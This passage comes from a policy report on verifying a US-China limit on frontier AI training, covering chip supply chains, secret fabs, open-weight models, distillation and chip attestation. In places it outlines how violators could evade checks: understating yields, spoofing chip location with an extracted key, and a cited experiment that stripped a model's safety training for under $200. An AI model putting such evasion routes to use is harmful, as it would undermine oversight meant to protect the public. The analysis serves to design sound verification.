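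A registry that began at the packaging plant would miss processors that a fab had reported as defective and secretly kept. A fab that claimed a yield of 25% when the true figure was 30% could hide one in six of its working processors. A fab with a true yield of 90% could hide only one in eighteen by understating its yield by the same five points. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the tests and see the rejects destroyed, especially at new producers, whose yields are low and change quickly.

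### China's second supply chain

Chinese companies now compete at every step, though they are much further along in designing chips than in making them.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | First homemade machines of an older type; a prototype light source for EUV |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | SMIC, at a generation TSMC introduced in 2018 |
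| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Small-scale production by CXMT |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei and more than a dozen others |

Chinese buyers are switching quickly from Nvidia to domestic chips. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-center AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites the research firm IDC. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports from the same data that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. A Russian-language report, *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), says the market totaled about two million chips and that nine of the eleven Chinese makers IDC tracks increased their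 shipments.

Those numbers are already large compared with what a violation would require. If an average Huawei chip is half as fast as an H100, the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 58,000 of them, or about 10% of what Huawei shipped in six months. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, training a model with the same capability would take 0.4% of those shipments after three years. If a registry failed to track 1% of those chips, the missing chips would be too few for such a run today but enough to train an equally capable model in 2029.

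Nearly all these designers depend on SMIC. It is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometer-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), so Huawei and its rival Cambricon have no other domestic source for them. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle than China's ability to design chips. SMIC expects supply to stay tight for another year, according to Pan and Baptista's *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (2026).

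SMIC's record revenue is weaker evidence of growing AI chip output than it looks. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not meet demand, but its co-chief executive said most of the surge came from supporting parts, such as power-management chips, rather than AI processors. SMIC doesn't publish the yield of its most advanced lines, so outsiders cannot work out how many usable processors it makes.

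Memory may be the tighter limit. No Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and the United States has banned HBM exports to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, to Chinese chip designers. About 20% to 30% of its stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so it has to make roughly two to three and a half times as many as SK Hynix for each good one. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to ANI's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

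Huawei already sells an AI card with 112 gigabytes of HBM that it says it designed itself, and it will not say who makes the memory. The supplier may well be a widely known factory, but foreign analysts cannot currently do the memory cross-check for China's most important AI chips.

China is furthest behind in lithography. Chinese companies cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so they use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. China has started producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use, as Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean lithography specialist, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that he had yet to hear of anyone mass-producing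 chips with a DUV machine that China had announced a few years earlier.

The Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source in autumn 2026 and claimed it produced more than 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company did not switch it on at the exhibition and seems to have measured its power before losses that ASML's figures account for. Western suppliers had sources of about 11 watts in 2012, and ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. If Langdao started from a similar point and progressed as fast as they did, it would have a commercial-grade source in about 2032, but someone would still have to build the rest of the lithography machine.

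### Forecasts through 2030 and beyond

Forecasters are predicting several different things, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, cited by Global Times | China ships 5 million high-end AI chips, up 83% in a year | 2026 |
| CXMT, according to ANI | Expansion of HBM production | 2027 |
| Huawei | Three new generations of its Ascend AI chips | 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
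| TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware | Langdao's EUV light source reaches the market | 2029 to 2031 |
| Ansari | Concentrated manufacturing stops giving governments leverage | About 2032 to 2036 |
| Experts cited by Jo | China still has no viable EUV machine | Until about 2036 |

TrendForce's figure of five million chips for 2026 is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure for the first half of the year, when Chinese customers received about two million chips, including Nvidia's. To reach five million, shipments in the second half would have to be 50% higher than in the first. If TrendForce's figure covers only chips from Chinese companies, shipments of those chips would have to nearly triple. The two firms probably count different products.

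Extending the trend to 2030 gives almost no guidance. At 83% growth a year, shipments would reach 56 million chips in 2030, nearly three times the number of leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide today. At 20% a year, they would reach about 10 million. Shipments depend on how fast SMIC can add advanced capacity and CXMT can raise its yield, and neither company has a long enough record at this level for a reliable forecast.

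Huawei expects to have its Ascend 960 chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with twice the performance, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A faster design does not increase SMIC's manufacturing capacity, but it means a violator would need fewer chips.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his own government's restrictions, so he had a reason to present them as working, but the evidence on EUV and memory supports his claim for the best chips.

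But China can make verification harder without catching up. A violator can make up for slow chips by using more of them, as in the earlier example of 58,000 Huawei chips. For a fixed-capability violation, American officials would learn more from how many chips China makes and where they go than from how many years its chips trail Nvidia's.

### A second national chain and many small producers

China's new chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the one it would replace. More than a dozen designers compete for the output of one advanced manufacturer, SMIC, and one company, CXMT, leads in memory. If China joined an agreement and let inspectors into SMIC's advanced fabs, CXMT's memory plants and the main packaging plants, the inspectors could count Chinese chips the same way as TSMC's. The obstacle to verifying Chinese production is therefore access to the factories rather than their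 number, because without inspections the United States would have to trust China's own figures.

China would likewise want to check the chips made for American companies. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which would not be a party to a US-China agreement. The US and China would need to arrange access to TSMC before either could rely on a registry.

New fabs outside China make less difference. They would give inspectors more sites to visit, but most belong to companies the inspectors would already be monitoring. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona and is expanding in Japan, and the Japanese company Rapidus hopes to start mass-producing advanced chips in 2027. TSMC's project in Germany is for older types of chip. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling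 of AI technology, according to VOA (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign.

Cloud companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, also leave chip manufacturing concentrated, because they rely mainly on TSMC. They do make the registry somewhat harder to run, because its operators have to recognize more kinds of chip, and a company that has chips made for its own data centers leaves fewer sales records than Nvidia does.

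Verification would be far harder with many small chip producers, because a verifier would have to watch hundreds of factories and could never be sure of having found them all. Current figures show no such trend for advanced chips. But verifiers could still face this problem if violators came to need only simpler chips, because far more companies can make chips that are ten or fifteen years behind the best. Each fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability makes such chips more useful to violators.

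### Could a state hide a chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out secret fabs for now because the factories are so large and complex, but they give no figures.

Suppose a secret fab makes processors half as fast as an H100, 60 to a wafer, with a yield of 30%. It gets 18 good processors from each wafer, so

wafers needed = 58,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,200

This is a tiny amount by industry standards. CXMT's three fabs can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and even a small line handling 3,000 a month would produce enough in about five weeks. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, about 120 wafers would be enough in three years.

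A violator could not shrink a fab in proportion to its output. Making even one advanced wafer takes hundreds of steps on many kinds of specialized machines, along with very clean air, pure chemicals, spare parts and experienced engineers. The violator would also need a source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging plant. Chips for running trained models can sometimes use ordinary memory, as Tom's Hardware points out, but powerful training chips such as Huawei's still need HBM.

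Chip production lines are slow to build even when the work is done openly. SwaySure, a Chinese memory company founded with state investment in March 2022, was still building its first line in November 2026, which uses much older technology than an AI processor needs. Another company, XMC, began building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month in early 2024, and nobody has confirmed any output. A secret project would probably take longer, since it could not openly recruit staff or call in the equipment makers when something broke. Five years seems a reasonable minimum for a state starting from nothing, though a state with a spare building, used machines and SMIC's engineers might be quicker.

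Verifiers could make secret chip production harder by tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. ASML has records of where it delivered its scanners, and owners depend on suppliers for maintenance. China's own DUV machines weaken this method, because only Chinese companies would have the records. An agreement would therefore need to cover the factories that build the machines, preferably before there are many machines to find.

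A government that already controls a large fab could take chips from it more easily than it could build a secret one. SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million eight-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026. The 3,200 larger wafers in the example equal about a quarter of one percent of that, although only a small part of SMIC's output is advanced enough. Inspectors who focused on finding secret fabs and trusted SMIC's reported yield would be guarding against the less likely method.

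### Do export controls preserve the chokepoints?

The case for export controls is that they have kept China dependent on a few foreign suppliers. SMIC has no EUV machines and CXMT struggles with HBM, and both would presumably be further ahead if they could buy equipment freely. On this view, the longer the controls delay Chinese chipmakers, the longer most of the world's AI chips will come from factories that the United States and its partners can inspect.

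Critics reply that export controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. SMIC used an average of only 75% of its capacity in 2023, but in 2026 it was raising prices. Tom's Hardware attributes most of the change to the controls, which left Chinese buyers with no other suppliers. In a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the following year, up from 30%.

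Many of the people who make this argument have something to gain from it. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies energy and government support, according to the Indonesian article *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). ASML's finance chief said the MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, as The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports. Both companies want to sell to China. Chinese state media make the same argument, and Beijing would like Washington to conclude that the controls are useless. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) adds that wider controls could lead other Asian countries to look for non-American suppliers.

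The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Bans on equipment and memory limit what Chinese factories can produce, while bans on finished chips give Chinese customers a reason to buy from those factories. A government that wanted to slow the growth of a separate Chinese supply chain would therefore keep the bans on equipment and memory and relax those on finished chips.

Selling finished chips would have another advantage for verification. Nvidia and TSMC can record a chip before it leaves for China, while only Chinese companies know how many chips Huawei receives from SMIC. As Nvidia's half-yearly shipments to China fell from about 1.2 million to 678,000, more of China's new computing power came from sources that foreigners cannot count. But better American chips would give China more computing power to misuse, and a verifier would still have to confirm that the chips stayed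 where the buyer said they were.

Relaxing the export rules may also come too late to win back Chinese customers. The United States already allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said China was ordering few of them because it wanted to develop its own chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible regardless of US policy. They were speaking to Chinese state media, but the weak H200 orders are consistent with their view.

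China still wants chipmaking equipment it cannot buy, so the United States and the Netherlands could offer SMIC some of those machines in return for allowing inspectors in its fabs. The trade would help China make better chips, and Washington would have to decide whether being able to count them justified that help. The offer will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese toolmakers improve, and very little once they can build an EUV machine.

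## Freely downloadable models and the value of checking development

Even a complete count of the chips that SMIC and TSMC make would only show who is able to train a model, and a state can download a model instead of training one. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish the trained parameters (weights) of their models. Anyone with enough chips can run and modify these open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer cannot undo the release, because other people already have copies.

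### How open release limits what verification can achieve

Suppose verifiers discover a government's secret attempt to train a model for cyberattacks and set the project back two years. If a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model after four months, the verifiers have gained four months. In general,

time gained = the shorter of (delay to the violator's own project) and (time until an equally capable open-weight model appears)

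This argument applies only to capabilities that somebody will publish. Its strength depends on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed models, which customers can use but not download. It also depends on whether open-weight models would keep improving if the leading companies stopped.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

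The test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it could plausibly be the better one. If it must score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in 2026 was 8 index points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that much progress, which is another reason to think four months is too short.

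The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

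These lags leave out several things that matter for an agreement:

- Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. Epoch AI warns that both make the true gap larger than its estimate.
- The lag differs between skills. On one test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months.
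- A lag describes how quickly open-weight models matched past capabilities. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.
- Equal scores do not mean equal danger. A company can monitor and ban the users of a closed model, but it has no such control over a downloaded one.

Six months is a more cautious planning figure than four for general capabilities, but to plan for any particular danger, governments would need a measurement of the relevant skill.

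### A halt that begins with open-weight models four months behind

Imagine the United States and China go further than the declarations in the earlier example and ban all training runs above 10^26 FLOP from January 1, 2027. On that day, the best open-weight model matches the best closed model of September 2026.

If open release continues, developers can keep training below the limit. The leaders have stopped, so open-weight models would reach the January level around May, or around July on Epoch AI's stricter test. The limit would probably not prevent this, since DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 compute figure speculative. Once open-weight models reach the January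 level, proof that China is not secretly training a model that good would be of little use to Washington, because both governments could download one.

The halt would still delay more powerful models. Suppose a model with the next dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP to train in January 2027. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a developer could train it within the limit after about two years. At 1.5× a year it would take nearly six years, and at 6× about 15 months. A cap on training compute therefore does not pause AI development, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under this agreement, whoever trained the new model could also legally publish it.

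If the agreement also bans the release of stronger models, the open-weight models of 2026 remain available, but the public does not get the last four months of progress or anything developers train later.

| What the agreement is meant to prevent | Open release continues | Agreement also bans release |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state has the capabilities of January's best model | Works for about four to six months | Works until the rival trains, copies or steals such a model |
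| Criminals or terrorists have them | Works for about four to six months | Works until someone leaks or publishes such a model |
| Anyone has more dangerous capabilities | Works until they fit under the limit | The same, but a developer who gets there may not publish the model |

A release ban would have to cover other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

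Checking for public releases is easy, because any government can download a published model and test it. But a release can't be undone, so governments would have to test models beforehand. Those tests would need to include deliberately retraining the model to cause harm, a kind of testing that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and risk of misuse. A developer that gave its model privately to a foreign government would escape all these checks.

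A release ban also delays some users much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with the formula

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average wait)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for an adequate substitute, because they can steal weights, copy a model through its outputs or use a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, wait 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the adversaries but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would gain the most from its release. The waiting times are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that open release is better. But if he is roughly right about who has substitutes, a release ban does more to keep a model from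 small groups than from a rival state.

### What a violator can build from an open-weight model

A violator who starts from a downloaded model skips most of the training and can remove the model's safeguards for little money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B with less than $200 of computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta used more than 5,000 times that amount to train the model, and even the lowest threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty is about 70 times that amount.

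Adding a new capability takes more. As a rough guide,

compute still needed = compute for the capability − compute already spent on the open-weight model

Suppose a capability needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in total. A violator who started from an open-weight model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which took about 10^25 FLOP to train, would need only another 2 × 10^24. For a 100-day run, that cuts the number of H100s needed from about 3,500 to about 580. If the capability needed 10^26 FLOP, the violator would save only a tenth of the compute. Open-weight models are therefore most useful for reaching capabilities slightly beyond their own. This estimate may understate the savings, since OpenAI reportedly got 18 months of improvement by training the same base model further.

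This creates a loophole in compute accounting. An auditor who adds up the chip-hours at a violator's sites would find 2 × 10^24 FLOP and miss the 10^25 that somebody else had already used to train the original model. Ansari, drawing on earlier research, lists further training of an existing model as one of four ways around compute thresholds. To close the loophole, an agreement would have to count the original training too, so inspectors would need to find out which model the violator started from.

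Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can reduce the compute further. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and concludes that better engineering alone does not explain China's apparent efficiency gains. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and neither accusation establishes how much compute the copying saved.

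By a rough calculation, the training part could take little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that text once would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which six H100s could perform in 100 days. The model would first need ordinary pre-training, which an open-weight model has already had.

A chip monitor is unlikely to notice six H100s. The company whose model is being copied is more likely to notice, as Anthropic did when it found the accounts, but not if the violator instead copies an open-weight model that the violator runs on its own hardware. During a halt, distillation could help open-weight models catch up with the best existing closed model, but it could not take them much further without a stronger model to copy.

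### Whether a halt would stop new open-weight models

Supporters of a halt can reply that open-weight models also come from training runs, so if verifiers stop those runs, the supply of new models will end. This reply is good only if the compute threshold is low. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped DeepSeek V4-Pro. The 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose would have stopped it, along with gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

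But a limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce, because a run of that size needs only a few hundred H100s. Verifiers would have to find small sites, which are the hardest for them to find, to control open-weight models by checking their development. A company that publishes its model under its own name is easy to catch, so the hard cases would be secret developers and anonymous releases.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, so that developers could not keep improving models below the limit. Verifiers would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, and rely on few people being willing to do such research in secret.

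Even without a treaty, companies can also stop publishing their models. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but in April 2026 it offered its new Muse Spark model only as an online service, according to Epoch AI's model list. Alibaba published a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but kept another large model closed that autumn and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in 2026. Moonshot, by contrast, restricted the use of its 2025 Kimi K2 models, but Epoch AI lists K2.5 and K2.6, both from 2026, as unrestricted.

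These decisions show that the lag depends partly on business choices. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing their models, the lag could grow quickly, and verifying development would become more valuable again. But a single well-funded company that kept publishing could prevent that. Two governments that wanted to rely on a longer lag would need a rule on releasing models, since Meta or Moonshot could change its policy again.

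### Checking how models are used

Even if anyone can download a dangerous model, verifiers can still try to check what people do with it. Running a model takes chips, and Ord argues that open-weight models matter less if good performance requires a lot of inference, because users have to pay for that inference. This argument is weaker for someone who needs only a few answers, as in the earlier weapons example.

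Hacking may fall under the same exception. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, a thousand attempts would cost about $1,200. No limit on compute would prevent attacks that cheap, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

Large-scale use is different. Suppose a government wants to run a million AI agents at once on a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, with every agent producing 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter,

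chips needed = 1,000,000 × 50 × 10^11 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 12,500 H100s

The real number would probably be higher, because chips usually work less efficiently during inference than during training. A single site of that size would draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for satellites to find it. A thousand agents would need only about 13 chips.

The government could also split the million agents among a hundred small buildings. Spreading out training loses some efficiency, but separate agents hardly need to communicate, so splitting them up loses little. Limits on the connections between chips would not help either, because they are designed to allow inference. Verifiers would again depend on a chip registry. Baker and colleagues include large-scale deployment in their verification goals and note that a state could hide it on declared or undeclared chips, just as it could hide training.

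Verifiers would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden inference on declared chips. The methods in Ansari's review that already have a commercial basis are mostly ways for a provider to control its customers.

| Purpose | Methods with a commercial basis | Methods not yet ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 of 6, including usage meters and customer identification | Classifying workloads; measuring power per request |
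| Verification | 4 of 7, including reports of capability tests and signed records of agents' actions | Attested inference; mathematical proofs of what a model computed; hardware certificates for each output |
| Enforcement | All 7, including output filters, usage limits and shutdown | None |

The three missing verification methods are the ones a rival government would most want, because they would reduce its need to trust the provider. Ansari expects attested inference to take two to three years and the other two to take five to ten. Some methods already in use offer much weaker assurance. For example, a provider's report of a capability test is not independent evidence that the result is true. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second expert checked seven of them, agreed with five, and was more cautious about the other two.

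Even if the missing verification methods were developed, they would cover only declared computers, so they would not reach someone running an open-weight model at home. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run. Governments might therefore do better to limit how many chips each side uses for a given purpose, such as running military AI agents, than to inspect what people ask. They could verify such a limit only if they could trust the data from the chips or from separate monitoring devices.

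## Security features built into AI chips

A chip that can report reliably on its own use would let verifiers check a declared data center with fewer visits and less access to confidential information. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic features needed for this. But Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers' data private, and convincing a rival government that the chip's reports are accurate is much harder.

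### How a chip proves what it is running

An attestation, or signed statement by a chip, takes four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret number, called a private key, in the chip's circuits. The chip signs messages with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its maker has signed its control software (firmware). If somebody has altered the firmware, the chip refuses to run it. Engineers call this secure boot.
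3. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. This is confidential computing.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number, the chip's identity and a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.

Under the imagined US-China agreement, the two governments could approve a program that counts the operations in a training run. The signed report would prove that the approved program was running, and the program could disclose the total without revealing the model or its data. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for testing models, in which each government could run agreed tests on the other's model without seeing its parameters. The fingerprint would show whether the tested model was the one in use.

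According to Ansari, confidential computing on current AI chips covers only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has said that a later generation will protect many chips working together. Until then, a chip can attest to a small task but not to a whole run.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for verifying large training runs. Firmware would save snapshots of the model's parameters during training and send their fingerprints to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later collect records from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training on a cluster that all parties trust. Nobody has yet shown how to do this both securely and efficiently.

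### Working out where a chip is

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a random number to a chip and times the signed reply, then

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip exported to Malaysia answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server. It is probably within 400 kilometers, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. The chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

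A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the signal. Verifiers therefore need a time limit that honest owners with poor connections can meet. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could use fast private fiber to make a distant chip seem close. If the limit were 25 milliseconds, a chip on Hainan with a direct fiber line to Singapore would pass, since its reply would take about 20. More servers near likely smuggling routes would allow a stricter limit, but anyone who took control of a server could falsify its measurements.

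The private key is the main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart. A smuggler who extracted it could put a copy in a small device in Malaysia. The device would respond on time while the chip was running in China.

Location checks are cheap for a large chipmaker. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives a figure of less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. But the checks start only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so they cannot reveal a theft during shipping until the chip fails to appear at its destination.

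Attestation can also expose replica servers that might fool a human inspector, because a replica cannot sign a message with the original chip's key. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number labels.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a method that needs no new technology. The authorities would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an office such as a US embassy. If an owner had secretly sold 1% of a large stock, a request for 100 chips would include at least one of the sold chips 63% of the time, and a request for 300 would 95% of the time.

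### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has begun to use reply delays commercially. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional program that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, also collects data on power use, temperature and configuration. The chip signs this data with a certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacture.

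An optional program is a poor defense against smuggling because operators can decline to use it, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia has since moved toward requiring it. In November 2026, it reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, it announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

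Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but provides cryptographic attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

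### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want to require such checks by law. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Supporters describe the Chip Security Act as stricter than its text. A House committee said in a press release that the act would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version also lets the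 Commerce Department waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would let the department accept periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for audits they expected. The department would have a year to introduce the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It could take about four years to require stronger mechanisms, or decide not to require them. If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines unchanged, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

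The act would leave two large gaps in verifying a US-China agreement. It covers advanced chips sent abroad, so it would not help China check the chips in American data centers or help the United States check those that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. It could still provide useful records of exported chips, but Rehman points out that the committee's text allows but does not require the department to keep a full list of locations and users.

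### Checking use with a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use a separate, secured processor beside the AI chip to check what the chip is doing, which its location does not reveal. In the version Ansari describes, the processor and chip share one sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data to or from the chip pass through the processor. The processor can count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and compare the work with rules that the governments have approved. It then signs a record for the verifier.

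Verifiers could also use these records in compute accounting, to check that the remaining capacity was too small for a forbidden run. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors make the processor erase its keys, and the processor can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

Experts disagree about how soon this could work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The FlexHEG designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari says nobody has measured how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip. If that processor failed, the whole system would fail.

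Designers could instead spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the AI chip. Ten thousand circuits with 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for good defenses. The cheapest option is to use the counters that the H100 already has for operations and memory use. However, firmware can access them, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering, so they suit cooperative companies better than rival states.

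### Which mechanisms are ready

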